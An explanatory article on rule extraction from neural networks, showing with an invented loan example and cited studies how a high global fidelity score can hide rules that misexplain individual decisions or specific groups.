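# Testing whether rules extracted from a neural network explain its individual decisions

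## Extracted rules and the fidelity score

Rule extraction, which researchers have worked on since the late 1980s, turns a trained neural network into a short set of if-then rules that a person can read. Researchers usually judge the rules by their fidelity score, which is how often they give the same output as the network on a set of test inputs. This score can be very high even when the rule for a particular decision is wrong, or matches the output but is misleading about the reasons for it. A rejected loan applicant cares about the particular decision, as does the auditor who has to sign off on it.

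A network classifier takes a row of numbers describing a case and returns a probability for each possible class. Its decision is the class with the highest probability, so a loan network that returns 0.83 for "approve" and 0.17 for "refuse" approves the loan. Layers of units connect the input to the output, and each unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights, because even a small network with 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units has about 1,500 of them, and a single weight rarely means anything on its own.

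An if-then rule has a condition and an output. The condition usually joins a few comparisons with "and", and the rule applies to every input that meets all of them. In a rule list, the rules have a fixed order and the first one that applies gives the output. An unordered set needs another way to settle conflicts, such as a majority vote among the rules that apply. Both kinds normally have a default rule for inputs that no other rule covers. In a decision tree, each internal node makes a comparison that sends the input down one of two branches, until the input reaches a leaf with an output. Each path from root to leaf is equivalent to one rule, whose condition joins the comparisons along that path.

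Here is an example, which is invented, figures and all. A lender has a network that approves or refuses loan applications on the basis of income, debt, missed payments and other details of the applicant. An analyst extracts four rules from it:

1. Income of at least 40,000 and no missed payments: approve.
2. Two or more missed payments: refuse.
3. Income below 40,000 and debt above half of income: refuse.
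4. Default, when no other rule applies: approve.

Some applications meet the conditions of both Rule 2 and Rule 3, but the rules do not conflict because both lead to refusal. The default rule covers the remaining applicants: those with an income of 40,000 or more and exactly one missed payment, and those with an income below 40,000, at most one missed payment and debt of no more than half their income.

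The lender could have fitted rules directly to past loans. The traditional reason for training a network first is that networks often predict better. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a much-cited paper from the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik wanted to keep that advantage while letting designers and users understand how a system reaches its decisions. They also hoped that readable rules would reveal unnoticed relationships in the data. More recent papers emphasize the need for auditing, especially in medicine, where a clinician may have to check the steps behind a diagnosis.

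### How extraction works

The simplest way to extract rules is to run many inputs through the network, record its output for each, and fit a small decision tree to those outputs instead of the true labels. This method does not use the network's weights. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that almost any algorithm for learning trees or rule lists can be used this way.

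TREPAN, the algorithm of Craven and Shavlik, adds some care to the recipe:

1. It labels all the training examples with the network's outputs.
2. At each node of the growing tree it looks for the comparison that best separates one output from the other. Ordinary tree learners run short of examples as the tree gets deeper. TREPAN makes up new ones, drawing a random value for each feature within the limits that lead to that node, and gets their labels from the network. Every split rests on at least 1,000 examples.
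3. It expands next the node with the most agreement to gain, which it finds by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those on which tree and network disagree.
4. It stops at a size limit, 15 internal nodes in the published experiments, or earlier if nearly all the examples at each remaining node get the same output.

On a heart disease data set of 303 patients, the resulting trees averaged about 12 internal nodes and gave the same output as the network for 94.1% of test patients. Their diagnoses were correct 81.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for trees that a standard algorithm had learned directly from the patient data.

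Other methods use the values computed inside the network. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced one called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE first fits rules that predict the network's output from the layer's values. The conditions of these rules concern hidden units, which is no use to a reader, so the algorithm then fits further rules that predict from the input features whether each condition holds. It combines the two sets of rules into rules from inputs to outputs, and pools the results from all the layers. Earlier methods of this type worked back through the network, replacing conditions one comparison at a time, and the number of combinations could grow very quickly.

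Extraction methods that look inside the network sometimes produce rules that agree with it much more often than rules fitted from outside, using only its inputs and outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built an artificial task with ten features, only two of which affect the label. The label is 1 when exactly one of those two rounds to 1, so neither predicts it alone. A tree fitted from outside found no useful split and produced a single default rule, which agreed with the network 53% of the time, while ECLAIRE's rules agreed 91.4% of the time. The comparison was a little uneven, because the outside method used only the training examples and did not generate extra ones as TREPAN does. On real data the gap is usually smaller. For a large particle physics data set, ECLAIRE reached 94.6% agreement with nearly 1,500 rules, while the outside method reached 94.1% with 150.

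Both approaches give approximations, though networks built specially for the purpose can allow an exact reading, as in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026).

Current methods differ more in how they search for rules than in their underlying principle. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and mutates them over 200 generations, and favours those that agree most often with the network. Some runs also reward brevity, which on one version of a breast cancer task shrank the average rule set from about 39 conditions to 1.5. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) starts from single decisions instead. It scores how much each feature contributed to each output, finds groups of features that often score high together, and draws boxes in those features around the examples that share an output. The paper tests this on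 50 networks for each of 14 data sets. On the credit data set HELOC, the rules used about 14 boxes per network and had a precision of 0.89, meaning that the network's output matched the rules on 89% of the inputs they covered.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Write N(x) for the network's output on input x and R(x) for the output of the extracted rule set. Over n test inputs,

global fidelity = (number of inputs with R(x) = N(x)) / n

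The formula depends on which inputs go into it. The population they come from, whether real cases or generated ones, is the evaluation distribution, and a fidelity figure means little unless its source names one. In the loan example the evaluation distribution is the lender's ordinary stream of applications. The analyst takes 10,000 of them and finds that the rules and the network agree on 9,680, which gives a global fidelity of 96.8%. (How the 320 disagreements divide among the four rules is a separate matter, and an important one.)

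Accuracy has the same form with the true label y in place of the network's output:

accuracy = (number of inputs with R(x) = y) / n

For the lender, y would record whether the applicant repaid. Fidelity and accuracy are equal when the network makes no mistakes and can differ when it does. Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that when there are two possible outputs and the network gets an input wrong, rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Raising fidelity to 100% gives the rules exactly the network's accuracy, even if the rules were more accurate before.

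Zhou argued that the choice between fidelity and accuracy depends on what the rules are for. People who want a readable classifier, and use a network as a step towards it, should measure accuracy and ignore fidelity. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, turns networks into rules partly so that they will run on small, low-power chips, and any set of rules that classifies well serves that purpose. People who want to understand the network they have should measure fidelity. For them, rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign, because they must be describing something other than what the network does.

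This advice is more than twenty years old, but people still confuse fidelity with accuracy. In *From MLPs to Logic* (July 2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie define fidelity by the formula above and warn that their rules only approximate the network, but their results tables list only accuracy. On breast cancer data, the network was right 94% of the time and their best four rules 92%. With two classes, the rules and the network disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. They disagree on 2% of cases if their errors overlap as much as possible and on 14% if the errors don't overlap at all, so fidelity could be anywhere from 86% to 98%.

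The same calculation gives a worse result for NeuroRule. Kodavanti and colleagues trained one breast cancer network only on patients whose measurements fell in the middle 80% of the range, then tested it on the rest. The network was right on 75.9% of the remaining patients and the extracted rules on 90.9%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15% of them, and the rules described the network poorly there. Kodavanti and colleagues take the rules' higher accuracy as a sign that short rules capture general principles, and it is a good result for anyone who wants a classifier.

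| Rules from | Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Global fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik | Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Craven and Shavlik | DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | Breast cancer subtype | 97.9% | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| Alsowail and colleagues | Breast cancer, four rules | 94% | 92% | not given; 86% to 98% possible |
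| Kodavanti and colleagues | Breast cancer, unusual patients | 75.9% | 90.9% | not given; at most 85% |

In the DNA task (finding promoters, the stretches where a cell starts to read a gene), the trees matched the truth more often than they matched the network they came from. An extracted model can also match its network better than it matches the truth. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a straight-line formula to the outputs of a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The formula explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but 67% of the variation in the real costs, while a straight-line formula fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. The study used regression with linear formulas, so its result applies to rules only by analogy, but it shows that a formula can agree closely with a network and still miss the part of its behaviour that makes it a good predictor.

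For the question of whether rules explain a network's decisions, then, fidelity is the right one of the two to start from.

### What a rule claims about one decision

Rule 1 applies to an applicant with an income of 52,000 and no missed payments. Offering the rule as an explanation means claiming both that the network approves this application and that it does so because the income is at least 40,000 and there are no missed payments. If the claim about reasons is true, changing the applicant's other details should not change the approval, and the network's output should depend on income and missed payments themselves, not on something correlated with them.

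Global fidelity tests only the claim about the output, and only on average. The formula counts how often R(x) agrees with N(x) and does not refer to features. Fidelity can be 96.8% over all applications but much lower for a particular group of applicants, and the person asking for an explanation may belong to that group.

Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, make a similar distinction between external fidelity, which is agreement in outputs, and internal fidelity, which is agreement in how the model reaches them. They study models that combine many decision trees, but the distinction does not depend on that type of model. External fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity, and they note that internal fidelity is hard to measure. One rough method is to rank the features by importance for the model and for the rules,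 then compare the rankings. This method still assesses the model as a whole. The equivalent for a single decision is local faithfulness, which is how well the rule given for that decision describes what the network does, and why, at that input and close to it.

Müller and colleagues give an example in which agreement with a network's outputs does not establish the reasons for them. They extracted two rule sets from one network that predicts whether a person gave blood during a certain period, using a different method of scoring features for each set. One set explains the output "did not give blood" with a rule about the amount of blood the person had given before. The other explains it by how recently the person last gave and how long ago they first gave, and leaves out the amount. Their precision, measured against the network's outputs, was 0.911 and 0.904. The two rules cannot both be complete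 accounts of what the network relies on for that output, and the scores are too close to help choose between them.

Some researchers now require more than agreement between a rule and a model. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines large pretrained models for data in tables, sets four conditions for accepting a simple rule as a stand-in for a model. The rule's predicted probabilities must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or above, its accuracy must be within three percentage points of the model's, and it must agree with the model on individual cases more often than chance would produce. The fourth condition is an intervention test, meant to catch rules that match the model's outputs but omit the mechanisms the model uses to produce them.

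## How a high average hides wrong explanations

The table shows how many of the 320 disagreements between the loan rules and the network fall under each of the four rules. Each application counts under the first rule whose condition it meets.

| Rule | Output | Applications covered | Same output as network | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 7,000 | 6,965 | 99.5% | 35 |
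| 2 | refuse | 400 | 380 | 95.0% | 20 |
| 3 | refuse | 300 | 180 | 60.0% | 120 |
| Default | approve | 2,300 | 2,155 | 93.7% | 145 |
| All | | 10,000 | 9,680 | 96.8% | 320 |

Rule 3 refuses applicants with an income below 40,000 and debt above half their income. The network approves 120 of the 300 applicants the rule covers, so the rule matches the network's decision only 60% of the time. These 300 applications are 3% of the total but account for 38% of the disagreements. The full set of rules still matches the network on 96.8% of all applications.

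The arithmetic behind this is simple. Divide the inputs into regions that do not overlap, and let region k contain a share w_k of all inputs. If the rules and the network disagree on a share d_k of the inputs in that region, then

overall disagreement = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + … + w_K d_K

For the loan rules this is 0.70 × 0.005 + 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.40 + 0.23 × 0.063 = 0.032. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) gives the same formula for squared differences between predicted probabilities. The paper is about surrogates, which are simple models fitted to imitate complex ones. An extracted rule set is one kind of surrogate. A surrogate can have a low total error but a high error in a small region around the input it is supposed to explain. In Burger's experiment, the error in that region was about twice the average.

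Since d_k cannot be more than 1, a region can lower global fidelity by at most its share of applicants. Global fidelity would be 95.0% if Rule 3 were wrong about all 300 of its applicants, and 98.0% if it were right about all of them. A global fidelity of 96.8%, reported alone, is therefore compatible with the rules being wrong about every member of a group that makes up 3.2% of applicants or less.

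The formula works just as well for regions other than those the rules define, such as age bands, postcodes or the network's two outputs.

### Refusals, and a rule that approves everyone

The network refuses 740 people. Rules 2 and 3 also refuse 560 of them (380 and 180 respectively), but Rule 1 or the default rule approves the remaining 180. The rules therefore reproduce 76% of the network's refusals, compared with 98.5% of its approvals. Refused applicants are the most likely to ask for a reason, but for about one in four of them the lender has no rule that explains the refusal.

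The overall score is high mainly because the network approves nearly everybody. A "rule set" that approves every application, without looking at it, agrees with the network 92.6% of the time. Burger's measure, Target-Model Skill, takes this into account by comparing a surrogate with a stated reference:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate) / (disagreement of the reference)

Skill is 1 for exact agreement, 0 for a surrogate only as good as the reference and negative for a worse one. Burger defines it with squared differences in probability. When approvals are coded as 1 and refusals as 0, the squared difference is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. With "approve everyone" as the reference, the loan rules have a skill of 1 − 320/740, or 0.57, which means they produce 57% fewer disagreements than approving everyone.

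Rule 2 accounts for most of the improvement over the trivial rule. Of the 420 disagreements that disappear, Rule 2 removes 360 and Rule 3 removes 60. Rule 1 and the default rule remove none because they approve, as the trivial rule does. An analyst could keep only Rule 2, refusing people with two or more missed payments and approving the rest, and still reach a global fidelity of 96.2%. This reduced version does not use income or debt.

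Cohen's kappa is an older correction of the same type. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two sets of outputs would reach by chance if each kept its own rate of approvals:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The network approves 92.6% of applications and the rules approve 93.0%, so chance agreement is 0.926 × 0.930 + 0.074 × 0.070 = 0.866, and kappa is 0.76. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* uses a threshold of 0.8 for average kappa over 49 data sets, which the loan rules would narrowly miss. Kappa and skill are better summaries than raw fidelity when one output is rare. But each is one number for the whole population, so neither would lead an analyst to Rule 3.

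### Why extraction produces uneven fidelity

Extraction methods usually aim for high average agreement, and the easiest way to get it is to do well on common cases. TREPAN chooses which part of its tree to refine next using the product w_k d_k from the formula above. In the loan example, this product is 0.0145 for the default rule and 0.012 for Rule 3. TREPAN would therefore keep refining the default region, where the rules are already right 94% of the time, before it worked on Rule 3, which is the correct order for raising average agreement.

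The demand for short rule sets makes things worse. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the aim of fitting a surrogate as a sum of two terms, which for rules comes to

cost = overall disagreement + λ × number of rules

where λ sets the price of an extra rule. Rule 1 can go at no loss, because the default rule approves the same people. Dropping Rule 3 sends its 300 applicants to the default rule, which is wrong about 180 of them instead of 120, so overall disagreement rises from 3.2% to 3.8%. As soon as λ is above 0.6 percentage points, the cost is lower without Rule 3, and the whole account of how the network treats poor applicants with heavy debts disappears from the explanation. The paper warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in this way.

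Rules with low coverage often exist to handle exceptions. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) found that rules for the usual cases were not enough to classify everything well, and that the many low-coverage rules handled the rare and exceptional cases. But readers still want few rules. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying explanations, uses a tree of depth 3, which has at most eight leaves, to imitate a large model that predicts high incomes. The tree's fidelity is 92.1%. According to the paper, a deeper tree would have higher fidelity but more complicated rules.

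The form of the conditions also causes errors. A condition such as "income at least 40,000" draws a straight boundary at right angles to one axis, while a network's boundary between two outputs can slant or curve. Suppose a network takes two features scaled from 0 to 1 and approves when the second is larger than the first. Its boundary is the diagonal of a square. Rules can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and the best staircase with n equal steps gives the wrong output on 1/(4n) of the square. If inputs are spread evenly, five steps give 95% agreement with the network and 25 steps give 99%. But all the mistakes lie along the diagonal. With five steps, agreement is only about 74% in the narrow band that contains the mistakes, and 50% right beside the diagonal. The people in that band are the borderline cases, for whom a small difference in circumstances would have changed the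 decision.

*IDSForge* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, describes two methods for extracting rules from a neural detector. The first fitted a decision tree to the detector's decisions and disagreed with the detector on 40% to 53% of the traffic, depending on the data. The paper attributes this to a single tree fitting the detector's nonlinear boundary too coarsely. The second, which produces rules with intervals, reached 93% to 95% agreement, but the paper still warns that the rule shown to an operator may not reflect the logic behind an alert. The shape of the boundary may not be the only cause of the disagreement, since both methods learned only from normal traffic and the detector's decisions, without any attacks.

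A shortage of rare cases affects most extraction to some degree. If the analyst fits the rules to 1,000 applications, about 30 of them will have the low income and high debt that Rule 3 describes, and the network will have approved about 12 of those. To find what distinguishes the 12 from the other 18, the analyst must split the 30 into even smaller groups, where a pattern is hard to tell from luck. *Integrative Windowing*, a study of rule learning from the 1990s, shows the effect on a chess task with 262,144 possible positions. The learner easily found rules covering more than 20,000 positions each from small random samples, but it needed much larger samples to find rules with low coverage. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) compared error rates by class in 26 cases, and examples of the rarer class had the higher error rate in all 26, partly because rules for the rarer class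 tend to cover few examples. These experiments measured errors against true labels, but extraction uses the same sort of learner and only replaces the labels with the network's outputs, so there is little reason to expect a different result.

Some remedies change the mix of examples. The windowing technique in *Integrative Windowing* starts with a small sample and keeps adding examples that the current rules get wrong, which raises the proportion of hard cases. TREPAN generates extra examples for the deeper parts of its tree. *CORTEX* (2025), which compares several rule extractors on data with unequal classes, trains its ordinary decision tree with weights inversely proportional to class frequency. With such weights, each of the network's refusals in the loan example would count as much as 12.5 approvals. Applying the same weights when measuring fidelity lowers the score of the loan rules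 to 87.1% and that of "approve everyone" to 50%.

Weighting by class would not fix Rule 3, though, because the rule's mistakes are people whom the network approves, and the new weights make those people count for less. Among the 300 applicants, the 180 refusals, weighted at 12.5 each, would have a total weight of 2,250, compared with 120 for the 120 approvals, weighted at 1 each. The learner would then be even less likely to find an exception to the rule.

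Exact agreement would avoid the problem, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes methods that require a surrogate to match the model's output on every input in a chosen domain. How hard this is to compute depends strongly on the kinds of model involved. Without exact agreement, some people get the wrong rule, and who they are is partly accidental. Two rule sets that each disagree with the network on 3.2% of applicants can disagree with each other on up to 6.4%. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) measured something similar for copies of networks trained on US census data. Even among copies with high fidelity to the original, a competing copy could give different predictions for up to 10% of individuals. Those copies were also networks, which are far more flexible than a short list of rules, so the figure for rules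 may well be different.

### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

Low fidelity in a small region raises a question of fairness when most people in the region belong to one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made one of the first broad measurements of this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a neural network on each of four data sets, which cover incomes, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then fitted surrogates to the outputs of both models and compared fidelity between sexes or between racial groups. None of the models received sex or race as an input.

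They use two formulas. Write F for fidelity over everyone and F_j for fidelity within group j. Then

gap from average = the largest value of F − F_j over all groups

gap between groups = the average of |F_j − F_k| over all pairs of groups

The first formula measures how far the overall figure overstates fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity, and the second measures how much fidelity differs between groups overall. The table gives both, in percentage points, for surrogates of the neural networks. Of the surrogates in the study, the decision trees most resemble an extracted rule set. LIME, a popular method for explaining single decisions, fits a small linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input.

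| Data | Groups | Tree: from average | Tree: between groups | LIME: from average | LIME: between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| Bar exam | 5 (race) | 11.5 | 7.4 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | 2 (sex) | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Balagopalan and colleagues summarise these results as gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 7% figure is roughly right for the trees, but LIME's largest gap between groups was nearly three times that. Most of the gaps for trees were small, and only the bar exam data produced a large one. Gaps were generally smaller for the logistic regressions, perhaps because a linear model is easier to imitate.

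For LIME on the income data, the gap between the two groups was 20.6 points, but the worse-served group was only 6.9 points from the average. The regional formula explains the difference. With only two groups, the worse-served group's gap from the average is (1 − w) times the gap between the groups, where w is its share of the population. Here 1 − w is about a third, so the worse-served group was about two thirds of the population, which in this data set means the men. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that the majority was sometimes the worst-served group for the trees and for the other global surrogate they tried, so an analyst who checks only minorities could miss a gap like this.

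In the intensive care data, too, a surrogate could achieve high fidelity just by predicting the most common output. The network predicted survival for 92% of patients, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone would have had a fidelity of 92%. AUROC is a stricter measure. Here it is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher risk to a random patient the network predicted would die than to a random patient it predicted would survive. The trees scored 73%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

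Unequal fidelity can also mislead an auditor who checks the network's fairness by calculating approval rates for men and women from the rules instead of from the network. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the resulting gap in approval rates will be off by exactly the difference between the rules' average errors for the two groups. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals cancel in each average. The loan rules wrongly approve 180 people and wrongly refuse 140, so overall they refuse only 40 fewer people than the network does. But if the wrong approvals fell mostly on one sex and the wrong refusals on the other, the rules could make a biased network look fair, or a fair one biased.

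Balanced training helped only partly. Balagopalan and colleagues refitted the trees on data with equal numbers from each group, which did little on most of the data sets and noticeably widened the gap on one. For LIME, they fitted once, then fitted again with more weight on the examples the first fit got wrong. For the neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets, though gaps of one or two points could remain. Balancing the data used to train the networks did not remove the gaps either, and on the bar exam data the trees' gap from average grew from 11.5 to 17.4 points.

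The estimate of practical harm is more speculative. It comes from a simulation of an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer decided correctly. The simulation's probabilities came partly from an experiment on beer reviews and partly from assumptions, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

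#### Later studies

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used the same two formulas to look for causes of the gaps between groups. They generated artificial data in which they could vary one property at a time, trained networks on it and explained the networks with LIME. The largest gaps, up to 27.6 points, occurred when a feature related to the outcome differently in different groups. When the training data left out part of one group's range of values, the gap reached 4.5 points. Leaving an important variable out of the network, or having few examples from one group, produced gaps of at most 1.6 points.

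Many people blame gaps on a shortage of data about minorities, an explanation that the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes to earlier researchers. The simulations suggest that this shortage is often a minor cause, which would help explain why balancing the data did so little. However, the simulations tested only LIME, which generates its own examples around each input, so a rule learner with a size limit may suffer more from a shortage of data.

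Mhasawade and colleagues also went back to the income data. Using LIME and a neural network, they found a gap of about 7 to 8 points between men and women, whereas Balagopalan's team had found 20.6. The two studies used different networks and different numbers of altered copies per explanation, and Mhasawade's team balanced the training data by sex in some runs, so a figure from one set-up can't be assumed to hold in another.

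The studies from 2025 and 2026 concern other kinds of explanation. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that score how much each word contributed to a language model's output. It used five fairly small models and compared the quality of the explanations for male and female sentences. Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference and 54.8% a difference of considerable size. In well over half of the runs, however, the model's task was to identify the gender in the sentence, so the two groups were also the two output classes, and a gap could be due to either the gender or the output. The most relevant task here was based on criminal records, where gender was only one detail among several. On the two standard measures of faithfulness, 63% of those runs still showed a significant difference.

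*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) studied prose explanations written by large language models and found gaps in faithfulness between groups. Certain feature values, rather than group membership itself, caused the errors, and those values were more common in some groups than in others. The same reasoning applies directly to rules.

The same thing can happen with the loan rules. Suppose 20% of applicants in one group fall under Rule 3, instead of the usual 3%, and the rest are spread over the other rules in the usual proportions. Suppose also that each rule is as reliable for this group as for everyone else. Fidelity for the group is then 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 97.9%, or 90.4%, more than six points below the published figure. No rule mentions the group, and the gap can arise even if neither the network nor the analyst treats its members differently.

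### The first test: fidelity by rule, output and group

An analyst should first break an extracted rule set's fidelity score into parts. This needs no new queries to the network if the analyst has kept the individual results. For each application in a test set not used in the extraction, the analyst records which rule applied, the outputs of the rules and the network, and any available group details, then counts how often the two outputs agree for each rule and group.

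Every percentage should come with the number of cases behind it and a confidence interval. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions because they work well when the proportion is close to 100% or the number of cases is small.

| Applications | Agreeing / total | Fidelity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,680 / 10,000 | 96.8% | 96.4% to 97.1% |
| Rule 1 | 6,965 / 7,000 | 99.5% | 99.3% to 99.6% |
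| Rule 2 | 380 / 400 | 95.0% | 92.4% to 96.7% |
| Rule 3 | 180 / 300 | 60.0% | 54.4% to 65.4% |
| Default rule | 2,155 / 2,300 | 93.7% | 92.6% to 94.6% |
| Network approves | 9,120 / 9,260 | 98.5% | 98.2% to 98.7% |
| Network refuses | 560 / 740 | 75.7% | 72.5% to 78.6% |
| Rules refuse | 560 / 700 | 80.0% | 76.9% to 82.8% |

Rule 3's poor result is not bad luck, since even the top of its interval is 65.4%. The last two rows measure different things and are easy to mix up. The rules refuse 75.7% of the people the network refuses, while the network refuses 80.0% of the people the rules refuse. An extractor can raise the first figure at the expense of the second by refusing more people, or the second at the expense of the first by refusing fewer, so a report should give both.

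Some recent papers on intrusion detection already publish part of such a breakdown. *IDSForge* reports fidelity along with separate rates for attacks and normal traffic. *DeepWeave* (2026) reports each rule's precision on held-out traffic and the share of the relevant attacks that it catches. For the loan rules, that share corresponds to the 51% of the network's refusals that Rule 2 accounts for and the 24% that Rule 3 accounts for, with the remaining 24% unexplained. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of test cases for which the fit is acceptable and flagging regions where the surrogate is unreliable. If the lender considered 95% agreement acceptable for a rule, the share would be 74%, made up of the applicants under Rules 1 and 2. However, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted their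 measures into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

The lender should then add a row for each group of applicants it has reason to care about, such as men and women or different age bands. These should include the largest groups and groups defined by characteristics the network never receives, since Balagopalan's team found their gaps in models that had no access to sex or race. A row with few cases will have a wide interval, and with 20 groups an analyst should expect about one interval to miss the true value by chance. If a single small group has a low figure, the analyst should therefore collect more cases before drawing a conclusion.

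When a group's fidelity really is low, splitting its row by rule helps to find the cause. If each rule is as reliable for the group as for other applicants, a larger share of the group falls under the weak rules, and repairing those rules will close the gap. But if Rule 1, for example, agrees with the network for 99.5% of all applicants and only 90% of this group, the network must be responding to something that Rule 1 leaves out and that is more common in the group.

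## Checking the rule that explains one decision

An applicant wants to know whether the rule is right about the decision on their application. The simplest check is to run the application through both the rule set and the network and compare the outputs. For example, an applicant has an income of 31,000, debts of 20,000 and one missed payment. Rules 1 and 2 do not apply, and Rule 3 gives a refusal because the debts are more than half the income. If the network's output is also a refusal, the rule passes this check. If it is an approval, Rule 3 can't explain the decision, however high the rule set's global fidelity is.

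*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) uses "hit" to mean that the explanation and the model agree on the case being explained. In one experiment, the researchers fitted a single decision tree to the outputs of each of several kinds of model on three data sets. The trees agreed with the models on 90.1% of cases for census incomes, 90.2% for reoffending and 88.0% for German credit, even though these were the same cases used to fit the trees.

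Explanations made for a single decision can fail this check too. The paper's method, LORE, generates about 1,000 artificial neighbours of one case and fits a small tree to the model's outputs on them. When the model was a neural network, the tree's output for the case it was meant to explain differed from the network's 2.0% of the time on the credit data, 1.3% on reoffending and 8.2% on incomes. LIME's output differed from the network's in 9.8% of the reoffending cases and hardly ever on the other two data sets.

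The tester should record the network's probability as well as its decision. Burger points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same decision, but a rule that disagrees with the network at 0.51 misses by much less than one that disagrees at 0.99. Near the boundary between two classes, an explanation can almost match the network's probabilities and still give a different class. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) therefore compares probabilities instead of classes.

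### Rudin's argument and a reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) considers an explanation model that agrees with the original network 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Rudin argues that a user who cannot tell which ones are wrong cannot trust any of them, and so cannot trust the network either.

Rudin also argues that explanations "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. This is a good argument about explanations of a whole network, but it is weaker for a single rule, which could match the network on every input it covers even if the network were too complicated to summarise elsewhere.

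A simple reply to the 90% argument is that anyone who can query the network can check whether the rule agrees with it on a particular case. In the loan example, this check finds all 320 disagreements, and the lender can tell those applicants that it has no explanation for its decisions. That is unsatisfying for the 180 who were refused, but better than a false reason.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, applied a similar idea to explanations that give each feature an effect. They added up the effects to get a prediction, fitting only an overall level, and measured how well the result reproduced the model on unseen data. They also damaged some explanations on purpose to test which quality scores would detect it. The damaged versions scored better than the originals on two common scores that favor explanations concentrated on a few features.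 This is a good reason to compare outputs directly before trying more elaborate tests.

Other defenders accept that explanations are approximations but argue that they still help. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on human experts even though the reasons experts give often don't match how they reached a judgment. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they had maps showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the system. But a benefit averaged over many scans is little help to a refused applicant who wants to know whether one stated reason is true. The dispute continues, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025).

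The reply to Rudin leaves two problems. Applicants, journalists and many regulators cannot query the network, and a rule can give the right output for the wrong reason. In Rudin's example, an explanation uses race to imitate a model that uses only age and criminal history.

Checking one case at a time can miss a bad rule, even with full access. Rule 3 covers 300 applicants. The network refuses 180 of them, and all 180 pass the agreement check. Each would be told that the loan was refused because of low income and high debt, although the network approved the other 120 applicants with low income and high debt. The tester can discover this only by looking at other applicants.

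### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures for this purpose. Consistency concerns the inputs that get the same explanation, and sufficiency the inputs that the explanation fits. Write e(x) for the rule given as the explanation of input x, and N(x) for the network's output as before. Let x' be another input drawn from the evaluation distribution. Then

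consistency at x = probability that N(x') = N(x), given that e(x') = e(x)

sufficiency at x = probability that N(x') = N(x), given that x' meets the condition of e(x)

Their example is a classifier that names the type of region shown in a landscape photograph. Suppose it labels one picture "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency depends on whether other pictures with the explanation "contains a zebra" also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency depends on whether every picture containing a zebra gets that label, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

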